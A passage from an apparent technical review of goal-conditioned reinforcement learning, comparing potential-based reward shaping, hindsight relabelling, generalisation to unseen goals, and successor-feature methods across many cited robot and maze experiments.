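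The minimum-time reward works only if the agent succeeds often enough early on. Vasan and colleagues counted how many times an untrained policy hit the target in 20,000 steps, and found that the count predicted how well the agent would later learn. The count depends on the time limit, after which the arm moves to a new starting position. On a real arm, an untrained policy averaged 13 hits with a 6-second limit and 7.8 with a 30-second limit. They aimed for at least 10 hits and trained four different robots from camera images, using 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience on each. On the two real arms they also trained with a guiding reward, the results followed the same pattern as in simulation, but the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster.

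### Tasks that random actions never solve

The tasks in Liu and colleagues' single-goal experiments are far below that threshold. Random actions never succeeded in 75 million steps on each robot-arm task, or in 40 million steps in a spiral maze. The contrastive agent's first successes came after these numbers of attempts, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
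| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Finding the way through a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Putting a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

They compared this agent with SAC trained in three ways, with a sparse reward, a sparse reward plus relabelling, and a dense reward. The dense reward was the distance to the goal in the maze and a benchmark's hand-written reward for each arm task. SAC rarely reached the goal with any of the three. With the dense reward, its return rose during training, so it was getting better at what the reward measured without completing the task.

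SAC with relabelling also failed, so this result doesn't show that relabelling beats shaping. The result depended on the contrastive algorithm and the form of its critic. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two-stream critic with one network that took the state, action and goal together, single-goal exploration stopped being effective. They also note that earlier methods had solved these tasks using dense rewards, so the failure of their dense baseline doesn't show that the rewards were useless.

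An agent that always aimed for the one hard goal did better than one given a range of goals, from easy to hard, that people had chosen. It also coped better in three out of four tests in which the researchers moved the object by up to 5 cm in each direction. The advantage of a single goal seems to conflict with Andrychowicz and colleagues' advice to vary the goals, but the two teams disagree only about which goals the agent should pursue while it collects data. Both trained their networks on many goals from the replay buffer.

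### Potential-based shaping on a humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a much larger problem than a grid or corridor. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run and turn at commanded speeds. After tuning a baseline reward until the robot ran reasonably well, they added three hints, which encouraged it to stay upright, keep its body at a height of 0.6 metres, and keep its legs symmetrical. One version gave the hints as direct rewards at every step, and another used them as potentials. They trained each version ten times with PPO and judged them all by the baseline reward.

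The potentials made learning only slightly faster and the final return only slightly higher. Their clearer benefit was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline alone. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Changing the weights made little difference with potentials, but heavy direct rewards led the robot to satisfy the hint at the expense of running well. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, because a body naturally leans and sways when it runs.

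Some of this robustness may be due to how weak the potential-based rewards were. Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the potential term because training was unstable with it, and they acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance. The formula for the robot arm's distance rewards also applies here. With a discount of 0.99, an undiscounted potential term ranks policies the same way as a direct reward with one hundredth of its weight, except in episodes that end in a fall. The robot's average height is consistent with this explanation, at 0.596 metres with the direct reward and 0.639 metres with the potential.

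This benchmark is also weak evidence about sparse rewards, because the baseline already rewarded the robot at every step for matching the commanded speed. That left less room for the potentials to improve learning.

### Comparisons since 2025

In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) extended the single-goal method to teams of agents fighting battles based on the game StarCraft. The goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. In four of the five scenarios, only the contrastive agents won any battles, and in the fifth they won about three times as often as the best alternative. However, every method received a reward only for winning. The competing methods normally also receive rewards for damaging enemies and penalties for losing health, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with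 their usual rewards.

Osman and colleagues tested contrastive PPO on 18 tasks, including six battles of this kind. It matched or beat PPO with dense rewards on 12 tasks and did worse on the rest. This is a closer comparison than Liu and colleagues' because both agents used PPO to update their policies. The researchers ran each method ten times per task for 80 million steps and searched automatically for settings when published ones were missing or worked badly.

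For robots that follow written instructions, Xu and colleagues found that relabelling beat GRPO with either a sparse reward or a dense reward from a model that scores progress on the original instruction. They changed the instructions in 40 simulated tasks so that the robot had to handle a different object or reach a different outcome from the one in its demonstrations. Relabelling took 6 training steps to match the performance at which GRPO with a sparse reward levelled off after about 30. On a real arm, 160 training attempts raised the success rate from 0% to 56% with relabelling and to 22% with sparse-reward GRPO. Xu and colleagues did not report a dense-reward result for the real arm.

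The training software may have put the dense reward at a disadvantage. It discarded any group of attempts whose average reward was too low or too high, because such groups usually contain little variation. It kept only 20–40% of groups with either the sparse or the dense reward, compared with 70–80% with relabelling. But a group with a low average can still contain useful differences in progress, which a dense reward is meant to capture. A filter based on variation within each group would have been fairer.

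A good shaped reward can match relabelling. *RoboBallet* (2025) plans the movements of several robot arms that share a list of places to reach. After a failed episode, it makes an imaginary copy of it in which some of those places lie on the paths the arms took. Relabelling worked about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward and took less design work, and the researchers chose it because it was simpler.

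Partial credit can also be essential without relabelling. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains models to solve puzzles by generating videos. With a reward only for complete success, the success rate over 1,000 training steps rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, a harder puzzle. The paper's remedy is a dense reward that gives credit for correct parts of the solution.

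### Relabelling when the reward is already dense

Relabelling helps less when the reward is already informative. If a designer rewards progress in the corridor, a failed walk that ends at cell 3 gives useful feedback about reaching cell 5. Storing the walk again with goal 3 adds less information, and the copies take up space in the buffer.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PPAAS*, cite earlier work to warn that careless relabelling with a dense reward can slow learning or slightly reduce performance, but relabelling helped in their own experiments. Their agent adjusts the sizes of components in an analogue circuit until the circuit meets targets such as gain and power consumption. The reward measures how close the circuit is to its targets, first under normal conditions and then across variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature. Removing relabelling lowered the success rate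 on one amplifier by more than 8%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit to the jumps in reward between these stages, which make the reward partly sparse even though it gives feedback at every step. They also gave relabelled experience lower rewards than the ordinary formula would. Without this reduction, the success rate was similar but varied more between runs. Relabelling can therefore still help when the reward is dense, if most of the difficulty lies in getting from one stage to the next.

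### What else changes between the agents

The learning algorithm can matter as much as the reward. Osman and colleagues compared their contrastive PPO with earlier contrastive methods, which learn off-policy. Neither side used a reward, so the differences in these normalised scores come from the algorithms:

| Task suite | Contrastive PPO | Earlier contrastive method |
|---|---|---|
| Navix: one agent, discrete actions | 0.995 | 0.702 |
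| JaxGCRL: one agent, continuous actions | 0.806 | 0.916 |
| SMAX: team battles | 0.956 | 0.840 |
| Connector: several agents, discrete actions | 0.955 | 0.909 |
| JaxNav: several agents, continuous actions | 0.692 | 0.626 |

A comparison with dense rewards that included only the off-policy version of the contrastive method would have made the contrastive approach look much weaker on Navix and stronger on JaxGCRL.

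The quality of the shaped reward matters too. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained a simulated arm with a camera near its gripper to pick up objects. One agent received the object's coordinates and a reward based on distance. Another received a mask marking the object in the camera image and a reward that grew as the object filled more of the space between the gripper's fingers. The agent with the mask and mask reward exceeded a 90% success rate in 9 of 11 runs, compared with 2 of 11 for the agent with coordinates and the distance reward. In the failed runs, the arm hovered near the object without grasping it.

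Both rewards are dense, but only the mask reward encouraged the arm to line up its fingers with the object. The improvement didn't come from the reward alone, because the agents' inputs also differed, and an agent with the mask and the distance reward also beat the one with coordinates. On the simpler task of reaching an object, Shahriar and colleagues found that the two rewards worked about equally well for agents with the mask.

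The effort spent tuning a reward is harder to see in published results. Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge that successful shaped rewards for difficult manipulation are usually more complicated than the ones they tried, and that designing such a reward may not be much easier than programming the robot's movements directly. Vasan and colleagues cite evidence that designers who work by trial and error tend to overfit a reward to one algorithm. A dense reward tuned for one algorithm may therefore be a poor baseline with another.

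Relabelling also depends on information from the designer. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a relabelling agent that normally uses the true reward function to decide which states achieve a goal. When the researchers counted only exact matches as successes, the agent's performance on simulated robot tasks fell significantly. With camera images as input, it learned to reach a target but made no real progress on pushing an object or moving one between bins. A goal test with a sensible tolerance therefore helps the agent substantially. Andrychowicz and colleagues' test checked whether the object was within a set distance of the target, so their relabelling agent relied on the same distance measurement as their shaped rewards.

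### A fair test

A fair test would compare four agents trained on the same sparse task reward: one with that reward alone, one with potential-based shaping added, one with relabelling added, and one with both. Jeon and colleagues' benchmark is the only one here built around potential-based shaping, but it had neither a sparse task reward nor relabelling.

All four agents should have the same network, inputs, time limit and rule for ending an episode. The potential should include the discount and be zero at the end of each episode. When the agent that uses both methods relabels a transition, it should recompute the potential for the new goal. Each agent should train once with varied goals and once with a single goal, since existing evidence is mixed on which is better. The experimenters should repeat the test with at least two learning algorithms.

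The test should include potentials of different quality, such as the straight-line distance to the goal, the length of the shortest route, and a measure that leads the agent into a dead end. Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, including any that a designer uses to improve the potential. The tuning tasks should be separate from the test tasks. Vasan and colleagues' count of early hits could help choose tasks that range from ones a random policy often solves to ones it never solves.

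Experimenters should judge every agent by the original goal test, not by its own training reward. They should report how many attempts each agent needed before its first success, how much experience it needed to become reliable, its final success rate and how quickly it reached the goal. Training should continue until all the agents stop improving, because the fastest learner may not end up with the best policy.

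A fifth agent could test whether shaping and goal generalisation work through the same mechanism. Its potential would be a value function learned from other goals, and training on those goals would count towards its total experience. If relabelling and shaping mainly supply the same estimate of progress, an agent with a good potential should gain little from relabelling. A large gain would mean that the two methods provide different information.

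## Whether networks reach goals they were not trained on

Relabelling can teach an agent about places it has reached, but anything it learns about other goals has to come from the network's generalisation. How hard this is depends on where the new goal lies. The corridor can illustrate three cases:

- The new goal lies between trained goals. The agent has trained on cells 1, 3 and 5 and now has to reach cell 4.
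- The new goal lies in a region without trained goals. The agent has trained on cells 1 to 3 and now has to reach cell 5.
- The new goal is further away than any in training. The agent has practised trips of one or two cells from every starting point and now has to walk from cell 0 to cell 5. It has reached cell 5 before, but only from cells 3 and 4.

Networks do best on goals that lie between trained ones. They can also reach more distant goals if their short trips cover the whole space, though they succeed less often as the distance grows. Goals in regions without any trained goals are the hardest to reach, and there is the least evidence about them.

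### The 2015 experiments

Schaul and colleagues ran early tests of whether networks generalise to new goals, using universal value function approximators. In the simplest tests, they removed the need for exploration by giving the network the true optimal values for some goals, then measured how well it did on others. They scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (random) to 1 (optimal).

One test used a single room of Lava World, a small grid with deadly lava blocks. The network received one picture of the agent's position and another of the goal. After training on a random half of the possible goals, it produced useful values for the other half.

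Training on a random half of the goals leaves few large gaps between them. In an open grid, a cell with four neighbours has about a 15 in 16 chance of being next to a trained goal. Neighbouring goals have similar descriptions and similar values, so the network only has to adjust slightly for an untrained goal.

A harder test used a grid of four rooms. The network trained on goals in three of them, then produced values for goals in the fourth. No training goal was close to the test goals, so the network had to apply what it had learned about one part of the grid to another. The policy scored 24%, give or take 8 points, which is better than random but far from reliable.

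Even this test did not use an unknown place, because the fourth room's cells had already appeared as starting points and the network could use some of the same features for starting points and goals. If the agent can retrace its steps, knowing how far a cell is from the other rooms helps the network estimate the length of the trip back.

Schaul and colleagues also tried learning without the true values. In the video game Ms Pacman, each goal was to eat the pellet at a particular position. They trained one network on separately learned value functions for 29 pellets. They then compared its predictions for five other pellets with value functions learned directly for those pellets. The two sets looked similar, but the comparison was mostly visual, and the researchers gave no success rate for the unseen pellets.

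When trained by Q-learning alone in a two-room grid, the network generalised well only if its training covered about a quarter of all state-goal pairs. This threshold doesn't hold for every task. The bit-flipping agent solved its task after training on a tiny fraction of the possible targets, because one rule worked for all of them.

Imperfect generalisation can still save a lot of training. In a three-room Lava World, a network already trained on other goals needed 1,000 samples to do well on new ones, while a fresh network needed 100,000. The earlier training sped up learning, much as a good potential does in reward shaping.

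### Reaching distant goals through waypoints

An agent that has mastered short trips could make a long one by aiming for a series of waypoints. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when it can do this without a separate planner. Their answer is a property called planning invariance: the policy takes the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w on the shortest route to it,

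π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

Suppose the corridor agent acts optimally from every cell for goals up to two cells away. It is in cell 1 and its goal is cell 5. Cell 3 is on the way and only two cells away, so the agent would take the right action if cell 3 were its goal. Planning invariance means it takes the same action when the goal is cell 5. This moves it to cell 2, where cell 4 can serve as the next waypoint. The agent therefore also acts optimally for goals up to four cells away, and by the same reasoning for goals up to eight, and so on.

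One way to get this property is to have the network estimate a distance d that obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g).

The two sides of the inequality are equal when w is on a shortest route. Such a distance is called a quasimetric if the trip out and the trip back can have different lengths, as when a robot can drop off a ledge but not climb back up. Myers and colleagues prove that an agent that always reduces a quasimetric distance can be planning invariant. Designers can build the inequality into the network's structure so it holds before training.

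The proof assumes that the agent can already make every short trip and has practised in every state. This rules out cases like the locked door between cells 3 and 4, because an agent that had practised every short trip would have tried that step. The theorem covers new pairs of familiar states, but not new states. Planning invariance also does not help unless the agent can make the short trips. A random policy is perfectly invariant because it ignores the goal, but it does not reliably reach even nearby goals.

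In practice, agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues call the fraction of success that remains after each doubling η. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a contrastive agent with a quasimetric network and about 0.5 for contrastive agents that used the straight-line distance between representations. If both kinds of agent started with perfect success, three doublings would reduce the success rate to about 51% with the quasimetric network and about 12.5% with straight-line distance.

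They point out that when η is at least 0.5, an agent's success rate added up over all distances is infinite, because each doubling adds twice as much new distance as the last while the success rate falls by no more than half. But this doesn't make distant goals reliable, since even with an η of 0.8, the success rate after ten doublings would be about 11%.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away. Some agents could reach goals beyond that range, but none kept its full success rate. The learning algorithm and the network's structure both affected how far the success rate fell. The quasimetric network's success rate also fell less than a standard contrastive network's in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, in tests at up to 50 metres.

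A quasimetric doesn't always help. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues found that a quasimetric network learned more slowly and succeeded less often than an ordinary contrastive one when an agent had to carry boxes around a grid. They suggest this is because every trip in their grid takes equally long in both directions, so a network that allows for a difference is needlessly complicated.

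### What deeper networks changed

Wang and colleagues improved performance by 2 to 50 times with deeper networks, but this mostly shows that depth helps networks learn the goals they are trained on. In the standard version of their U-shaped maze for a four-legged robot, for example, the training goals include all the test goals. Depth did produce new behaviour in a simulated humanoid, which learned to vault over the wall of its maze with a 256-layer network. Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers.

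To test generalisation, Wang and colleagues changed the four-legged robot's maze so that it trained only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart. The test goals were further away, with the easiest at 4 units and the whole route spanning 6. A 4-layer network reached only the easiest goal, a 16-layer network had moderate success, and a 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest goal. They did not report this test for 1,024 layers.

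Plots of the learned values suggest why depth helped. In a related maze, the robot had to move away from the goal before it could approach it. The 4-layer network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even if they were behind a wall. A hand-designed distance reward that ignores walls has the same flaw. The 64-layer network gave high values to places along the passage that led around to the goal.

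Deeper networks still needed suitable experience. In another experiment, a deep and a shallow network both learned from data collected by one agent. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent had a deep network, but both learners did badly when it had a shallow network and explored poorly. Depth also brought little or no improvement when contrastive agents learned from fixed datasets, or when agents used standard algorithms based on Bellman updates.

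### Combining pieces of experience

Researchers can test whether an agent combines short trips by training it only on recordings of short trips and testing it on longer ones. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built *OGBench*, a large set of such tests for agents that learn from fixed recordings. In its "stitch" datasets, each recorded trip covers at most four cells of a maze, and an agent may have to combine up to eight trips to reach a test goal. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) reports that the longest test distance in the giant maze is 30 blocks.

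The same mazes also have datasets of long recordings, in which the robot travels to one random goal after another. Comparing the two shows how much of an agent's success depends on having seen long routes. These are success rates for a simulated four-legged robot:

| Maze | Hierarchical agent, long recordings | Hierarchical agent, short recordings | Contrastive agent, long recordings | Contrastive agent, short recordings |
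|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 96% | 94% | 95% | 53% |
| Large | 91% | 67% | 83% | 11% |
| Giant | 65% | 2% | 16% | 0% |

The hierarchical agent, HIQL, has one policy that picks a waypoint and another that moves towards it. It combined short paths well in the medium maze but almost never did so in the giant one. Park and colleagues attribute its advantage partly to its value function, which estimates the value of the best policy. The contrastive agent instead estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, which stops after a few cells.

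Goals that involve combinations of objects can be as hard to reach as goals that involve long routes. In another task, a robot arm has to produce a target colour pattern by pressing buttons, each of which changes its own colour and its neighbours'. With nine buttons there are 512 patterns, and the best of six methods succeeded 95% of the time. With 24 buttons there are 16,777,216 patterns, and the best success rate was 12%.

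Agents have since become much better at these tasks. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) starts from goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy a recorded action when the goal is a state reached later in the same recording. Such a policy never trains on a start from one recording and a goal from another. Lawson and colleagues therefore train a generative model to predict where an agent could end up if it switched between the recorded behaviours. The model learns with a form of Bellman update, so it can join one path to the end of another. This model supplies half of the policy's training goals.

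| Test tasks, trained on short recordings | Success without imagined goals | Success with imagined goals |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through mazes | 31% | 79% |
| Four-legged robot in mazes, using images | 29% | 56% |
| Robot arm moving cubes and pressing buttons | 13% | 52% |

In the giant point maze, success rose from 0% to 54%. A control experiment shows that extra data was not the main reason for this rise. When the generative model could only predict futures within a single recording, average success in the point mazes was 37%. With the robot arm, longer recordings without imagined goals gave 44% success, and imagined goals did better.

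The arm still succeeded only 31% of the time with three cubes, and HIQL was still better in the image-based mazes, with an average of 69%. Lawson and colleagues collected new recordings for the point mazes because the agent in the original ones often sat idle at its goal. Their point-maze results are therefore not directly comparable with the 2024 ones.

Training on imagined goals also changes what success on an unseen goal means. The recordings never contain the whole trip to that goal, but the policy may have trained on an imagined version of it. In that case, the generalisation happens mainly in the generative model, and the policy only has to learn from the model's predictions.

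### When distant training goals do harm

Training an agent on distant goals can make it worse at reaching nearby ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on relabelled goals at various distances. At test time, a perfect planner gave each policy a series of waypoints at a fixed distance, so all the policies faced short trips of equal difficulty. Policies trained by behavioural cloning did much worse if their training goals had been more distant.

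This happens because a distant goal provides less information about what to do next. Suppose a robot has moved three objects into place. It could have moved them in any of six orders, so we can tell which object it moved first from the arrangement shortly after that move, but not from the final arrangement. A policy trained mostly on final arrangements learns to rely on the current state and make little use of the goal, even when the goal is close.

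Policies trained by reinforcement learning suffered less, because their value functions provided extra information about which actions led to the goal. A mixture that favoured nearby goals but included distant ones could also work well. Mixing in unrelated states as goals hurt every algorithm. Zhou and colleagues reduced the damage by training each long-distance policy to respond to input changes in the same way as a policy trained on short trips.

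Lawson and colleagues' success with distant imagined goals doesn't contradict this, because half of their training goals still came from the recordings, which may have kept the policy responsive to nearby goals.

### What variety in training buys

In the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed as a rough first approximation that a network generalises to new values of a feature only if that feature varied during training. For example, training an agent only to go to yellow pyramids does not push it to learn a rule that works for pyramids of any colour.

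Agents trained on XLand, DeepMind's large collection of automatically generated 3D games, succeeded at many new games without further training. Shah predicted that they would still fail at goals that the training language couldn't express, such as moving all the pyramids near each other, and in worlds that didn't closely resemble XLand. Shah also said that agents needed a lot of variety to generalise decently in ProcGen, a set of generated video games, with between 500 and 10,000 levels required.

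The rule fits the results on goals. Training on goals in a random half of a room's cells varies the goal's position throughout the room, and training on short trips from everywhere varies the start and the goal together. Training on three rooms does not vary anything in a way that includes the fourth room.

A designer can sometimes fill that gap with knowledge of the task. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* builds rotational symmetry into the network, so that rotating the robot's state, action and goal by the same angle leaves the estimated value unchanged. What the agent learns about pushing an object north then also applies to pushing it east. In simulated manipulation tasks, this agent needed less experience than ordinary contrastive agents and generalised better across positions.

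Training on varied tasks helps networks generalise, as training on varied positions does. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a robot policy by reinforcement learning on 45 manipulation tasks and tested it on five others. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's success rate on those five from about 50% to 69.9%, so much of its ability on new tasks came from the training before that.

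### Telling generalisation from coverage

An agent can reach an unseen goal without much generalisation if its training covered almost everything nearby. This is easier to check in Bortkiewicz and colleagues' grid of boxes, because the states are discrete and the experimenters can tell exactly which ones have occurred. In one test, the agent trained on carrying boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid, then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A deep Q-network succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four.

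The agent may have failed because it cannot combine the two trips, or because it entered unfamiliar states on the way. It sometimes carried one box towards the final quarter too early, which left the boxes in an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

A second test used only states the agent had seen in training, but paired start and goal in a new combination. The agent trained with three boxes, one of which was always already in place, and then had to move all three. Most methods did well, including contrastive learning, which has no explicit mechanism for combining paths. Enlarging the network that estimates values narrowed the gap between training and test performance more than changing the algorithm did.

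Bortkiewicz and colleagues' approach suggests that experimenters should search both the list of goals they gave the agent and its recorded experience for the test pairs. An agent sent to a goal 3 units away may wander further, and a relabelling or contrastive learner will then train on the longer trip.

Researchers should compare the network with two simpler agents. One uses a table with a separate entry for every state, action and goal, and learns from the same experience. Q-learning in such a table can combine paths that share a state, so if this agent passes a test, a network could pass it too without generalising. The other agent heads for the trained goal nearest to the new one. If it does almost as well as the network, the new goals were too close to the trained ones.

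Tests should include cases where a simple pattern fails, such as a goal that is close in a straight line but behind a wall. The agent should not have encountered the required route during training, but it should have encountered the wall, since otherwise a failure would only show that it lacked information. Experimenters should also report success at each distance from the training range, because an average can hide a sharp drop at the largest distances.

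High scores on trained goals cannot replace tests on new goals. The Alignment Newsletter summarises an experiment in which a network learned part of a table of sums in modular arithmetic. After about 1,000 updates, it fitted the training entries but did terribly on the missing ones. With up to a million updates, its answers on the missing entries often suddenly became perfect too. Low scores on new goals also need a closer look, because the agent may be competently pursuing a different goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates this possibility across more than 100 ways of training an agent.

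## What each approach needs before it can be applied to a new task

A network that generalises well to unseen goals helps with a new task only if someone can express that task as one of its goals. Shaping works with any task that has a reward, but the designer has to find a measure of progress on that task. The table lists what the designer must supply for each approach, assuming that the multi-goal agent also uses relabelling.

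| | Shaping | Goal generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the task | A reward for the new task | A goal space that contains the new task |
| Recognising success | The same reward | A goal test that works for every goal in the space |
| Recognising progress | A progress measure for this task, ideally a potential that is 0 where episodes end | Nothing |
| Reusing failed attempts | Nothing | A map from each state to a goal that it satisfies |
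| The environment | No special condition | Actions whose effects don't depend on the goal |
| Earlier practice | None | Reachable goals related to the one wanted |
| When the work falls due | With every new task | Mostly once, before training |

Once the requirements in the right-hand column are met, a new task requires little more than naming a goal. In their 2022 survey, Liu and colleagues also list a distribution of practice goals for the agent, which someone has to choose.

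One way to avoid these choices is to treat everything the agent can observe as a possible goal, as Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) did on three standard environments in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*. One problem is that some of these goals may be unreachable. In a grid of 48 cells, 10 were cliff cells that sent the agent back to the start, so it could reach at most 38. An agent that picks its practice goals evenly wastes about a fifth of its attempts on the cliff cells. Their agent still found the best path slightly sooner than a deep Q-network trained on the task's own reward.

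The second problem, that every goal was a full observation, was harder to work around. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, success means passing a certain position at any speed. But an observation contains both position and speed, so every goal specified both, and the agent got no credit for most ways of completing the task. It reached the harder of two hilltops only intermittently. Åström and colleagues are now working on goals that specify a range of values.

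### Four tasks

| Task | Shaping | Goal generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block to a point | Fits | Fits |
| Keeping a pole balanced | Fits, but the reward is already frequent | Fits if the agent earns reward for staying at the goal |
| Crossing a room without breaking anything | Fits if the reward registers breakages | Fits if the goal includes the condition of the breakable objects |
| Finding a proof | Poor, for lack of a reliable progress measure | Poor, unless failed attempts prove something useful |

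Both approaches suit the block-pushing task. A designer can shape the reward using the distances from the gripper to the block and from the block to its target, and relabelling lets the agent learn from a push that stops short by treating the block's final position as the goal.

The task of balancing a pole has no end state. The pole starts upright, so a goal test for "upright" passes immediately. Under Schaul and colleagues' definition, in which nothing after reaching the goal counts, the agent has succeeded before doing anything. The designer can instead give a reward at every step that passes the test. Liu and colleagues describe goals of this type, such as keeping a simulated cheetah running at a set speed. Relabelling may not add much, though, because a fallen pole fully meets the goal "lying flat", and keeping it there takes no skill.

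Shaping isn't really needed for the pole either, because the agent earns reward from the first step. If a designer adds a potential for being close to vertical, it should be positive. The final potential is 0, so the agent then loses its remaining potential when the pole falls. If the potential were minus the angle, the agent would get a bonus when the pole fell. The optimal policy would be the same, but the bonus would mislead the agent early in training.

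In the third task, an agent that knocks over a vase on its way to the door ends up in the same place as one that walks round it. If goals are positions, relabelling stores both walks as successes, and discounting favours the shorter one through the vase. The designer can change the goal to "at the door with the vase intact" if the state shows the vase's condition. This doesn't help with damage that leaves no trace, such as waking a baby who is asleep again by the time the agent reaches the door. A reward can penalise the damage when it happens. Shaping then only has to measure progress towards the door, and policy invariance ensures that the shaping reward doesn't make it worthwhile to break things.

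A computer can check a proof, so theorem proving has an excellent goal test. Attempts can also be mapped to goals, because any lemma that an attempt proves completely is a goal it reached. But a failed attempt may prove only trivial lemmas, or none. Moving a block nearly to its target is useful practice for reaching the target, but proving a similar statement may not be, because two mathematical statements can differ by one symbol even when one has a short proof and the other is false.

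The condition on the environment can also fail in theorem proving. In many proof systems the agent works backwards from the theorem, so the theorem is part of the state, and replacing it would change the situation in which the agent acted. Only a self-contained part of the attempt can be relabelled. For shaping, the obvious measure of progress, the number of subgoals left to prove, is unreliable because a good step may split one subgoal into three, and a step that closes an easy subgoal may leave an impossible one.

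### Relabelling with other reward functions

Hindsight experience replay only works for tasks where the aim is to reach a goal state. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) extends relabelling to any family of reward functions r(s,a,z), where z is a list of numbers that defines the task. For a robot, z might contain a target, the position of an obstacle and the penalty for using energy.

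When goals are positions, a suitable replay goal is easy to find because it is wherever the agent went. With a general reward the learner has to search for a task that the episode would have been good at. The main method in the paper works as follows:

1. Draw 100 candidate tasks at random from the family.
2. For each candidate, compute the return that the new episode would have earned, and do the same for a set of recent episodes.
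3. Choose the candidate on which the new episode beats the largest share of the recent ones, and store the episode again under that task.

Labelling each episode with the task that gives it the highest return would not work. If one task in the family gave 1 more reward than the others at every step, every episode would get that task's label.

Suppose a robot takes a curved path to a spot on the floor. The path is mediocre if the floor is clear, because a straight line would be shorter, but very good if there is an obstacle inside the curve. Li and colleagues found that their method placed an imaginary obstacle there. Hindsight experience replay moved the goal to the end of the path but had no basis for placing the obstacle, and it learned more slowly.

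Across six simulated environments, the method reached better final performance than the alternatives, in some cases with only 20% of the experience. In one environment, a simulated cheetah had to trade off speed, rotation, height and energy. Ordinary relabelling can't be used there, but the method's relabelling helped even though the reward was dense.

This makes the room task feasible if the family of rewards includes penalties for hitting things. But the designer now has to write a formula for the whole family and be able to compute it for any stored transition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also open to hindsight bias.

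### Rewards made of features

Another way to prepare for new rewards is to learn what a policy will cause to happen, and to decide later how much each event is worth. The designer chooses features φ, numbers that register events such as reaching the door or breaking the vase. A task is then a list of weights w, and its reward is φ · w. The successor features ψ(s,a) of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it can expect to collect. The policy's value on any task is

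Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w.

Suppose that the straight route breaks the vase on its second step and reaches the door on its third, while a detour reaches the door on its fifth step and breaks nothing. With γ = 0.9:

| Route | Door feature | Vase feature | Value if only the door counts | Value if breaking the vase costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Detour | 0.6561 | 0 | 0.6561 | 0.6561 |

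An agent that has stored both policies can switch to the detour as soon as someone sets a penalty for breaking the vase, without more training. In general, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of its stored policies in each state. If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored one.

In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) combine this with a UVFA. Their network ψ(s,a,z) takes a description z of a policy, so it can estimate successor features even for policies that the agent has never followed. They trained agents in a 3D room containing TVs, balls, hats and balloons, using four tasks that each rewarded collecting one type of object. The test tasks combined rewards for several types, each with its own weight, and some used negative weights for objects that the agent should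 avoid.

All the agents did fairly well without further training, although none had encountered a negative reward before. The agents with successor features did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs. Reusing the policies for the four training tasks worked best at first. When Borsa and colleagues trained the network on a wider range of policies, directly using the policy it produced for the new task worked almost as well.

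The agent can only handle rewards that are weighted sums of its features. If the designer left out a feature for a vase, for example, they can't later assign a reward or penalty to it. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, add that reaching arbitrary goals would take one feature per goal, so a continuous space would need infinitely many.

### Agents pretrained for any reward

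Touati and Ollivier remove the need to choose features in advance. Their forward-backward method rests on the fact that a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward:

Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′,a′) r(s′,a′).

The sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The successor measure M is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a′ in state s′ after starting with action a in state s. M doesn't involve the reward, so an agent can learn it before anyone has specified a task.

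The method trains two networks, F and B, so that

M(s,a,s′,a′) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)

for each policy π_z in a large family, where ρ is how common the pair is in the training data. When a reward arrives, the agent computes a single list of numbers,

z = E[ r(s,a) B(s,a) ],

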